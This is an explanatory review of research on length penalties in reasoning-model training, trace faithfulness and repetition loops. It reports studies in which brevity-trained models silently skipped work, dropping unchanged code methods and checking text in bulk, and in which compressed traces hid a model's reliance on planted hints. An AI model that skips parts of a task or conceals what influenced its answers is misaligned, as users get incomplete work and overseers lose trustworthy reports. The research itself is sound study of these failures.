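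Two checks make it less likely that the correction merely damaged the models. Training had pushed two versions away from thinking and lowered their accuracy, and reversing that drift made them more accurate. Equivalent changes in a random direction had almost no effect. The correction made outputs more repetitive, but 91% of the accuracy loss remained when Liu and Honavar counted only responses that ended normally.

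Developers offer a non-thinking mode because it is fast and cheap, and an improvement that depends on the model deliberating again may make it slower. In one model, the strongest artificial push towards thinking lengthened responses so much that more of them hit the token limit, and accuracy fell four points from its peak. A fair comparison of training methods therefore needs token counts for each mode as well as accuracy. The percentages apply to one direction in three models working on competition mathematics. The gain that remained after the correction may come from better direct answers or from a form of leakage that this direction doesn't capture.

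### Skipping part of the task

Two researchers looked for side effects of length penalties in a short project in early 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-8B, on about 2,400 of the mathematics problems that Arora and Zanette had published. The model wrote a group of eight answers to each problem. The researchers used Arora and Zanette's penalty, which lowers the reward of correct answers that are long for their group, and like them left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

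The main version was trained for 100 steps at a penalty strength of a = 0.4. A more compressed version was trained for 60 further steps at a = 0.6. The largest reduction left the model's output at about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up in the runs that were checked, but each check sampled only one answer per problem and so would reveal only a large drop.

The clearest example of a shortcut came from a spelling task. The researchers told the model to count the errors in a 2,500-token text containing one misspelling, "independant". The original model recited the text word by word, checking each one, and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. The main penalised version was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and reported no errors. These failures, about eight in 100 attempts, would account for most of the ten-point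 drop. The model chose this approach at the start of its trace, so the penalty had affected its method as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word.

A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. But the test used a single text with a single error, and it compared the trained model with the model before any RL. Comparing the trained model with one trained for the same number of steps without a penalty would show how much of the change came from the penalty.

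The researchers found a different omission in a programming test. The model received the code for a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that called it, and return the complete result. The researchers ran each task 50 times with the original model, a version trained without a penalty and the most compressed version. On two tasks, the compressed version's success rate dropped sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then often stopped, leaving out the methods that followed.

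In both tasks, the missing methods needed no changes. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later method called the function being moved and therefore needed an edit, the compressed model's performance recovered fully. The model could evidently still write to the end of the class, and stopped early only when the rest could be copied unchanged.

The model's output left out methods, so pasting it over the original file would delete them and break any code that relied on them. But the researchers concluded that the model still did the essential work and dropped a minor requirement. They also had a language model read the reasoning traces for signs of the omission. It found none because the compressed model had not written down any decision to leave the methods out.

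This model was never rewarded for either omission, because it was trained only on mathematics problems. It seems to have carried a habit of brevity from that training into other tasks, much as Ling and colleagues' model became too brief on hard problems after training on easy ones. A developer who checks only accuracy on the training task would not notice this.

The researchers also tested refusals, using 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. They expected brevity training to favour short refusals over ones that give a reason, and they found this in all three models: Qwen3-4B, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Arora and Zanette had trained, and an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. The share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly, and not in the same direction for each model.

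They found no notable change in ordinary conversation. They took 100 real user requests from the WildBench chat dataset and compared answers from Qwen3-4B trained for 100 steps with and without the penalty. A language model judged the answers for confident errors, confusion, inappropriate tone, and too much or too little information. The two versions scored almost the same on all of these. With only 100 requests, the test could miss a problem that affects a few answers in a hundred. The omissions appeared in long, repetitive jobs, where a shortcut saves the most tokens, and this result suggests they were not part of a general decline in quality.

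### Do shorter traces conceal more?

Developers read reasoning traces partly to find out what influenced an answer, so brevity training could do harm if it removed that information. Researchers can't check directly whether a trace faithfully describes how the model reached its answer, so they often plant a hint. They ask a model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam-style test, then ask them again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness score is the share of these switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

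Arora and Zanette ran this test on about 5,000 questions and searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" or "Professor". Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 62% before training. After training with penalties of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, it scored 58%, 48%, 52% and 52%. A comparable model that had not learned to reason at length scored 30%. They concluded that compression generally makes traces less faithful, but the evidence is limited because the score doesn't fall steadily as the penalty grows. They also give no score for a model trained without a penalty, so the RL itself could account for some of the decline.

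The Qwen3-4B study reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter definition of faithfulness. A language model judged each trace and counted it as faithful only if the trace used the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that mentions the professor's opinion, states an intention to work independently and then arrives at the professor's answer would pass a search for "professor" but fail this stricter test.

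They applied both methods to the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. The word search gave results consistent with the published figures for all but one version. Under the stricter test, the same models became more faithful as the penalty increased. Both findings can be true, as this invented example of 100 switched answers shows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trace never mentions the hint | 40 | 50 |
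| Trace mentions the hint but doesn't rely on it | 40 | 15 |
| Trace gives the hint as a reason | 20 | 35 |
| Score for mentioning the hint | 60% | 50% |
| Score for depending on the hint | 20% | 35% |

The stricter test is better for detecting hidden influence. If a model mentions the hint in its trace but claims to disregard it, the trace may mislead a reader more than one that never mentions the hint, yet a word search would count it as faithful. But the stricter test relies on another model to judge what counts as a reason.

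Faithfulness also rose under the stricter test in the two models that the researchers trained themselves. Short traces may have been more faithful to begin with, so the penalty could have raised faithfulness just by producing more of them. To check this, the researchers compared Qwen3-4B traces of similar length from before and after training. The traces from after training were still more faithful, and in the most heavily penalised version the change in length did not explain about 59% of the increase. The researchers found no convincing cause for that 59%.

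They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant factor in the answer. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the other model to admit that the hint had influenced the answer. This held even when both models were asked about the same trace.

A further objection to both ways of scoring is that a trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful, as Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A model performs many computations in parallel, so any sequence of sentences describing them has to be selective, and some omissions may make a trace incomplete without making it false. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a related reason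 for omissions, which is that sentences in a trace generally help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help. If so, a length penalty could remove the mention along with other text that doesn't contribute to the answer.

The paper on efficient reasoning training avoids relying on the hint test alone. Its authors, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, used L1, ThinkPrune and the Kimi penalty to train three models with four to eight billion parameters. They measured faithfulness by whether a trace helps another model predict answers to similar questions:

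faithfulness = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the trace and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting, mainly because the trained models more often gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, which no explanation could fully predict.

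One task was to predict diabetes from patient records. Before training, Olmo3-7B's predictions almost always followed the patient's glucose level, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1, its traces still gave glucose as the deciding factor, but its predictions followed glucose less reliably, and its faithfulness score dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%. But shorter traces were not always worse. The Kimi penalty cut the length of Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and the model's overall score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

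Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a second model could tell from the trace that something in the prompt had influenced the answer. When the influence was the user's own opinions, the second model did about as well after brevity training as before. It did worse on medical questions with an added line such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". With L1's shortest target, 512 tokens, detection became clearly less reliable in all three models. For a version of Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

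Many of that model's shortened traces mentioned the colleagues' opinion only as agreeing with a medical argument that the model presented as its own. The share of such traces rose from 11% to 37%. They would pass a test that checks only whether the hint is mentioned, even though they don't acknowledge that the model relied on it. Heavy compression therefore concealed the model's reliance on the hint, whereas the other study of Qwen3-4B found that compression made reliance more visible. The studies used different penalties and questions, and neither shows which of these differences reversed the result.

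How often models mention the hint in the hint test also depends on its position in the prompt, and Claude models acknowledge it more often when it points to a wrong answer. All the models trained for brevity in these experiments have eight billion parameters or fewer and received that training on mathematics. Independent researchers can't readily repeat the tests on full traces from most leading commercial models, because outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning. The hint test also checks only for influences that researchers put in the prompt, so it would not have exposed the missing methods in the programming task, where nothing in the prompt suggested leaving them out.

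## Length penalties designed to protect accuracy

Length penalties reduce accuracy partly because of how training compares answers within a group, so researchers have tried to fix the comparison while keeping the penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* identifies two faults in penalties that apply only to correct answers. Wrong answers distort the average against which correct answers are compared, and a fixed penalty per token is largest for questions that need long reasoning.

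An invented example shows both faults. A model gives four answers to a hard question and four to an easy one. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 − g × length, with g = 0.0001, and a wrong answer gets zero. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Question | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
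| Hard | Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.60 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Hard | Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Hard | Two wrong answers | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Easy | Correct, 200 tokens | 0.98 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Easy | Two correct, 400 tokens each | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Correct, 600 tokens | 0.94 | −0.02 | 0 |

The correct answers to the hard question average 5,000 tokens. The 4,000-token answer is shorter than that, yet the penalty cuts its advantage from 0.50 to 0.35. The formula for a correct answer's advantage explains why:

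advantage = (1 − s) − g × (length − s × average correct length)

Here s is the share of answers in the group that are correct. With s = 0.5, the formula compares the answer with a baseline of 2,500 tokens instead of 5,000, because wrong answers contribute no length to the average. The gap between the two correct answers is 0.20 with either baseline, but both receive less credit for being correct, and this credit shrinks further as correct answers become rarer.

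The other fault is that, among correct answers, the penalty can be larger for necessary working than for padding. On the hard question, 2,000 extra tokens that may be necessary working reduce the reward by 0.20. On the easy question, 400 extra tokens that are probably padding reduce it by 0.04.

### Separating length from correctness

The proposed repair, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates separate advantages for correctness and length:

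advantage = accuracy advantage − b × length advantage

accuracy advantage = own score − average score of the other answers

length advantage = s × (own sigmoid(z) − average sigmoid(z) of the other correct answers)

The score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b sets the strength of the length penalty. As in Arora and Zanette's penalty, z compares an answer's length with the lengths of the correct answers in its group. Wrong answers have a length advantage of zero. Multiplying by s weakens the length penalty on hard questions, where few answers are correct.

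With b = 0.2, the 4,000-token answer in the example gains 0.05 for its length and the 6,000-token answer loses 0.05. The pressure to be brief is now stronger on the easy question, where the shortest answer gains 0.08 and the longest loses 0.08.

The researchers trained DeepSeek's small reasoning model and DeepScaleR, a version of it that had already been through RL, on 2,470 past competition problems. Both models have 1.5 billion parameters. Each cell shows average tokens and accuracy over four mathematics tests.

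| Training | DeepSeek model | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6,612; 65.0% | 4,522; 72.5% |
| RL, no penalty | 6,061; 68.1% | 4,182; 72.5% |
| GRPO with a linear penalty | 4,747; 64.6% | 2,981; 68.3% |
| DDCA | 4,908; 68.5% | 3,095; 72.2% |

DDCA saved almost as many tokens as the linear penalty and avoided an accuracy loss of about four points. RL without a penalty accounts for most of the DeepSeek model's improvement, so the benefit of DDCA is shorter answers with little or no loss of accuracy. DDCA also saved more on easier problems, shortening DeepScaleR's answers by 60% on GSM8K and by 26% on the 2025 AIME.

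The researchers then tested the DeepSeek model with each half of the fix removed from its training. Without the scaling by s, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 21.9%, the same as before training, compared with 26.5% for the full method. Without the separate baseline for correct answers, accuracy was 25.4% and answers grew from 9,616 tokens to 11,111. A one-point difference on a 30-question test means little, but the change in length is hard to reconcile with the explanation that wrong answers made the penalty too harsh. If they did, removing the separate baseline should have restored their influence and shortened the answers.

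### Penalising length only once the model is right

A penalty can also do harm if it starts before the model has found methods that work. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the Kimi penalty from the start of training on logic puzzles, and the model's outputs quickly collapsed to a very short length. Their "lazy" penalty applies only under three conditions.

- The answer is correct.
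- It exceeds the shortest correct answer in its group by more than a set tolerance, 200 tokens for the puzzles.
- The share of correct answers in the current batch is within a set margin, five percentage points for the puzzles, of the best so far.

While the penalty is active, a correct answer within the tolerance earns a bonus of 0.5. Beyond it, the length term is:

0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

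Suppose the correct answers in a group have 300, 450, 800 and 1,300 tokens. The first two get a length term of 0.5, so the model gains nothing by shortening a 450-token answer to 300. The 800-token answer gets 0 and the longest gets −0.5. Wrong answers get no length term.

On puzzles involving two to eight people, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 93% accuracy, compared with 79% for RL without a penalty. Its final answers averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. Applying the Kimi penalty as a separate stage after ordinary RL gave 82% and 763 tokens, but didn't reduce the tokens used in the first stage. The lazy penalty reduced average length over the whole run by 40%.

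In three mathematics set-ups, it reduced that average by 11% to 33%, while accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.7 points, so the large gain on puzzles may not carry over to other tasks. With no tolerance, or with the penalty always active, the puzzle model wrote shorter answers but made more mistakes.

Penalising length only in correct answers does not guarantee stable training. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus for short correct answers and varied the weight of a length term for wrong ones. All three runs with the wrong-answer term collapsed, including one that weighted it at 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers. That run's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% before training to 65.4% by step 800.

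Of two runs of the correct-only version, one collapsed to 59.6%. The other ended at 84.4% with 59% fewer tokens, but lost more than three points in its last 200 steps. The version with a term for wrong answers collapsed in all three of its runs. With so few runs, this is weak evidence that the term caused the collapses, although Lee and colleagues report a similar pattern across 11 reward designs.

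Their explanation is that GRPO magnifies even a tiny length term when every answer in a group is wrong. This would explain why a weight of 0.01 was enough, but it assumes that longer wrong answers lose more reward. The formula printed for these runs penalises shorter wrong answers more, so the mechanism remains uncertain.

Lee and colleagues propose their own fix, which still gives the bonus only to correct answers. It compares each answer's length with a running average of the lengths of recent correct answers, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. On MATH500, it cut token use by 62% and kept accuracy close to the starting model's.

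Exempting wrong answers from a length penalty is different from leaving them out of training. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) left them out and gave a reward of 1 to correct answers within a target length and 0 to longer ones. The reward then depended only on length, so the model learned to give short answers regardless of correctness, and its outputs collapsed after about 400 steps.

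### Adjusting the penalty to meet a target length

The best penalty strength not only differs between models but may also change as a model learns. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, let the developer choose an average length instead, and adjust the penalty during training to reach it. They write this as a constrained optimisation:

maximise E[r] subject to E[length ÷ target − 1] ≤ 0

E means the average over questions and answers, and r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a price, the multiplier λ, to breaking it:

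E[r] − λ × E[length ÷ target − 1]

Training alternates between two steps. RL updates the model with λ fixed, and the program then updates λ from the average length of the latest answers:

new λ = λ + η × (average length ÷ target − 1)

The program keeps λ between 0 and 1, and η sets how fast λ changes. With a target of 4,000 tokens and η = 0.005, an average length of 9,000 tokens raises λ by about 0.006 in one step, and an average of 2,000 lowers it by 0.0025.

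Taken literally, the formula would pay the model for answers far below the target. LEASH therefore charges only for the excess:

reward = r − λ × max(0, length ÷ target − 1)

It then limits the result to between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns 0.8. A wrong answer already has the minimum of −1, so its length doesn't change its reward. Li and colleagues introduced the limit to prevent extreme rewards, but it also means that LEASH penalises only correct answers for length.

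In training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty weight λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. The average answer on the training problems shrank from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target, and stayed there. With the penalty gone, the reward favoured neither shorter nor longer answers. The table shows results on four mathematics competitions.

| Model and target | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy | Accuracy change with λ fixed |
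|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 | −62.7% | +0.8 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 12,000 | −26.2% | −1.0 points | −2.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 | −38.4% | −5.5 points | −5.7 points |

The last row shows the method's limit. The update to λ depends only on length, not accuracy, so it keeps raising the penalty even if the target is too short for the problems. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) instead adjusts the penalty based on the model's performance, relaxing it when shortening hurts performance. That method cut tokens by more than half with comparable accuracy.

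### Different targets for easy and hard questions

A single average length target can't suit both a school exercise and an olympiad problem. A simple remedy, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), multiplies the penalty per token by the share of the group's answers that are correct, as DDCA does. But ALP also penalises wrong answers, and Lee and colleagues blame this for collapse. Nohara and colleagues used ALP successfully on three models, although one run failed and they had to restart it. Their runs lasted 180 to 480 steps, while the earliest collapse that Lee and colleagues record came at step 600.

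Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, removed the per-token penalty. In their method, LASER, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus 0.5 if it is within the target length. An overlong correct answer loses only the bonus, whereas a hard cap like ThinkPrune's treats it as a failure. The bonus is the same for every length below the target, so shortening an answer further does not increase the reward.

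The extended version, LASER-D, sets a separate target for each of three groups of questions. It counts a question as easy if the model gets more than two-thirds of its attempts right, hard if it gets fewer than a third right, and medium otherwise. At regular intervals, such as every 20 steps, the program samples answers to about 500 training questions and looks for the shortest target that satisfies this rule in each group:

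share of answers that fit within the target × assumed number of correct answers ≥ 1

With eight attempts per question, the assumed numbers are six for easy questions, three for medium and one for hard. The easy target therefore has to leave room for only a sixth of the model's answers, while the hard target has to leave room for all of them.

| Model and training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
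|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B before training | 8,213 | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens | 3,598 | 72.2% | 51.9% |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, a = 0.2 | 2,273 | 68.5% | 48.1% |
| LASER, one fixed target | 4,158 | 73.6% | 54.4% |
| LASER-D | 3,315 | 75.4% | 58.3% |

LASER-D has the highest accuracy in this comparison and uses fewer tokens than the simple cap. On a 32-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues tested only a variant that is more lenient towards long wrong answers. This variant used 38% fewer tokens and reduced accuracy by about one point. They point out that the model already solved over 76% of the training problems, so it had little left to learn from that data.

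*DLER* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, argues that accuracy falls mainly because of poor RL optimisation, not the penalty's formula. It keeps a plain cap on length and changes the training, for example by normalising rewards across the whole batch rather than within each group. It reports outputs over 70% shorter, with accuracy above all earlier baselines.

Wu and colleagues also got good results from a simple cap by choosing the training questions carefully. Training only on questions that the model answered correctly at most half the time led to collapse, which they attribute to a shortage of rewarded answers. Training only on easier questions was stable and gave about the same accuracy on the 2025 AIME as training on the full set.

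They applied their recipe to seven Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Average accuracy on that test held steady or rose for every model, and answers became roughly 15% to 47% shorter. For three models, however, the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by one or two out of 30. That drop is too small to establish that the models can solve fewer problems, but average accuracy alone would not reveal such a loss.

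### Why accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate length, which gives developers a reason to shorten answers even when tokens are free. Accuracy declines at long lengths because the sampled answers are scattered, and they measured this scatter with two quantities. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that give an answer other than the most common one.

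Both can rise together, as in this invented example. It assumes that a sample is correct only if it matches the most common answer and that answer is correct.

| | Medium length | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Mode accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Mode leakage | 15% | 25% |
| Accuracy of a single sample | 60% × 85% = 51% | 66% × 75% = 49.5% |

The medium length works better for a user who takes a single answer, while the long one works better for a user who takes a majority vote over many answers, though it uses much more compute.

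The token limit alone does not explain the decline. When Nohara and colleagues doubled one model's limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the pattern remained, and most answers that had exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one. The same model's accuracy on programming tasks also peaked and then declined.

The 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, was an exception. Accuracy on it rose with length across the whole range for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. The best length evidently depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the model, which supports setting different targets for different questions.

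### Answers that nobody can check

All these repairs need a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. DDCA uses the share of correct answers, the lazy penalty uses the shortest correct answer, and LASER-D uses correctness to sort questions. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues rely on correctness even more directly, by penalising only the tokens a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer. The model has no confirmation while writing that its first answer is right, so this penalty may also discourage checks that would have caught a mistake.

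Even a reliable check measures only part of what a reader wants. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes adding a length penalty to RL for a seven-billion-parameter model that had to decide whether stories contained plot holes. The average output fell from 115 tokens to 17, and accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. But an author who wanted to know where the plot hole was and how to fix it would learn very little from 17 tokens. The researchers expect length penalties to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

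Advice, summaries and explanations often have no single correct answer, and an accurate reply can still omit an important exception. A developer could ask another model to judge completeness, but the length penalty would then depend on a second proxy score. Yuan and colleagues warn that an unreliable correctness signal can put length pressure on answers that aren't truly correct.

In mathematics, developers can use accuracy scores to judge whether a length penalty has removed useful reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10% of the reasoning behaviours they counted during training with a LASER variant. Because accuracy on the AIME improved, much of the lost backtracking was probably unnecessary. A developer whose model summarises contracts would have no such score to show whether a similar drop in backtracking had made the summaries worse.

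## How repetition loops start

A model can start looping without a length penalty or any other flaw in its reward. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute looping to errors in learning, where a model's probabilities differ from those in its training text. They argue that some of these errors make the model more likely to repeat an earlier step than to take any particular new one.

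### How often reasoning models loop

The researchers gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. Most of the models were students, which had learned to reason by imitating text from a larger teacher model (distillation). The table shows the greedy decoding results from the paper's corrected version of October 2026.

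| Model | Learned from | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (a teacher) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then some RL | 45% |

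Larger models looped less than smaller ones from the same family. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in only 4%, so copying loops from the teacher's text is unlikely to be the only cause. The student is also about a twentieth of the teacher's size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of size.

The researchers also compared looping on each model's five hardest and five easiest problems, judged by that model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. In three of the four model families, looping was significantly more common on the hard problems. The two Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens, a loop that could happen only on problems they had solved.

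The strict threshold keeps ordinary repetition out of these figures. When the researchers instead counted any 10-token sequence that appeared ten times, QwQ-32B's looping rate rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra responses they inspected were false alarms, such as solutions that needed to reuse a long algebraic expression. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and students looped more than their teacher.

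The threshold also excludes loops in which the wording keeps changing. To look for these, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, counted the failed attempts at the 2025 AIME in which the model repeatedly resumed from a step it had already rejected. With greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failed attempts by DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, 52% by the 7-billion version and 44% by the 14-billion version. With top-p sampling, the shares fell to 48%, 38% and 28%.

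In *Circular Reasoning*, by contrast, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. They tested models on 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They also separated loops of repeated sentences from loops of cycling digits, which resolves part of the disagreement. For DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate of sentence loops fell from 45% to 37% and then 36%. For Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion, it fell from 10% to 5% and then 4%, while the rate of digit loops rose from 19% to 26%. Larger models may therefore be less prone to restating their reasoning but no less prone to cycling digits. Distillation had no consistent effect, though one distilled version of Qwen3-8B looped about half as often as Qwen3-8B itself.

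Two leading commercial models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on only 5% to 7% of the same problems, almost always in digits. Newer open models still loop. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic and English models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on data full of reasoning traces, they looped in 13.8% of test responses on average, at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.6.

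### Why repeating can be the safest prediction

Suppose that at certain points in a solution, the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and restates something it has already written 30% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the teacher would always make progress. A student learns from many such points, and the step that makes progress differs from one to the next. If the student can't predict which of n equally common steps suits the problem, it can learn only how often each one occurs overall. It then gives each of these steps a probability of 0.7 ÷ n, while restating, which is easy to recognise as an option everywhere, keeps its probability of 0.3.

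| Steps the student can't tell apart (n) | Probability of each hard step | Probability of restating | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | Progress |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | One of the two hard steps |
| 3 | 23% | 30% | Restating |
| 5 | 14% | 30% | Restating |
| 10 | 7% | 30% | Restating |

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, and their Proposition 3.1 proves that such a student can't do better under standard training. Let p be the teacher's probability for the easy step, and suppose that n situations are equally common, each with its own correct hard step. Training minimises the average of −log(probability) over the steps the teacher actually took. For a student that gives the easy step probability q₀ and the hard steps q₁ to qₙ in every situation, that average is:

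loss = −p × log q₀ − ((1 − p) ÷ n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

Because the probabilities must add up to one, the loss is lowest when each probability equals the weight on its logarithm. This gives q₀ = p and a probability of (1 − p) ÷ n for each hard step. If the student put the whole 0.7 on a single hard step, its predictions would improve in one situation, but its loss would be infinite in all the others because the correct step would have a probability of zero.

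The student in this example still gives hard steps a combined probability of 70%. Greedy decoding chooses the easy step because it compares options individually, and the easy step is the most likely single option once n exceeds (1 − p) ÷ p, or about 2.3 when p is 0.3. This causes a loop only if the easy step leads back to the same decision. Restating a fact does, because the model still has the same hard step to take.

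The formula also suggests why ordinary chat models often loop less than reasoning models. If restating and backtracking made up only 5% of the choices in a model's training text, the student would have to confuse more than 19 hard steps before the easy one became the most likely choice. The chat version of Phi-4 barely looped, and the researchers think this is because chat data contains far less restating and backtracking than reasoning traces do.

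The proposition compares whole reasoning steps, each a run of tokens, but a real model using greedy decoding picks one token at a time. If ten confusable steps all begin with "Let", their probabilities add up at that word, and the model may start one of them instead of restating. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't always write the most probable complete step, which is the one the proposition identifies.

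A trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B looks like an example of risk aversion. In the problem, twelve letters are randomly split into six pairs, and each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order. The model had to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. It counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order and never moved on to which pairings would put G in the last word.

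The researchers cut the trace where the final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to check whether each contained a key insight. GPT-5 identified a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

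### A test on star graphs

Pipis and colleagues built a small task in which they could list every step a model might take next, which nobody can do for a real model. They adapted it from a puzzle in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The puzzle uses a star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a hub. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections and the name of a goal at the end of one path, and must write the route from the hub to the goal. An easy method is to trace the path back from the goal and reverse it.

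Standard training fails to teach this method. Every node after the hub has only one onward connection, so the model soon learns to look up the next node in the list without considering the goal. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) calls this a "flawed cheat" and explains that once the model has perfected it, the model can learn only from the choice at the hub. Learning that choice is then at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is hard to learn gradually because a prediction that ignores even one bit is no better than a guess.

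To add an easy, repeatable step, Pipis and colleagues put a separate start node before the hub and trained on random walks instead of direct routes. At each node, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. If the model can't distinguish between five paths at the hub, it should give each a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start would then be the most likely step, so greedy decoding should choose it. From the start, the model would move to the hub and return again.

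A model with 85 million parameters, trained on two million such walks, moved back and forth between start and hub at low temperature, much as predicted. It eventually left along one of the paths because its probability of jumping back gradually fell with repeated visits. But its choice of path was essentially arbitrary, so its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing. A perfect learner under greedy decoding would have gone straight to the goal.

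With shorter paths, the same model learned the right choice and stopped looping under greedy decoding. The researchers then trained smaller models on this easier task to test the effect of size alone. Under greedy decoding, a 12-layer model never returned from the hub to the start, while a two-layer model returned about 10 times per walk on average and a one-layer model about 53 times. This is stronger evidence about size than the AIME comparison, because the researchers trained all three models on the same task with the same settings.

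The smaller models overestimated the probability of the easy step, jumping back to the start, which was their one departure from the proposition. With each walk weighted equally, the average probability was 0.36 for the two-layer model and 0.53 for the one-layer model, compared with 0.30 in the walks they learned from. The large model also overestimated it early in training. Pipis and colleagues suspect that neural networks learn simple, common patterns first and too strongly, which would make loops more likely than the proposition implies.

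### Returning to the same mistake

The second cause they identify doesn't require a hard step. In another version of the task, the training walk chooses a path from the hub at random, follows it to the end and goes back to the start if it has reached the wrong node. A perfect learner would give each of the five paths a probability of 20%. A real learner's probabilities are slightly off, but this would matter little if the errors varied from visit to visit, because greedy decoding would then try different paths and find the goal in about five visits on average.

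A path that the model slightly favoured on one visit to the hub tended to stay the favourite on the next. The paper calls this pattern temporally correlated errors. The most visited path had an average probability of only about 21%, but greedy decoding always selects the most probable option, however small its lead, so the model kept taking that path.

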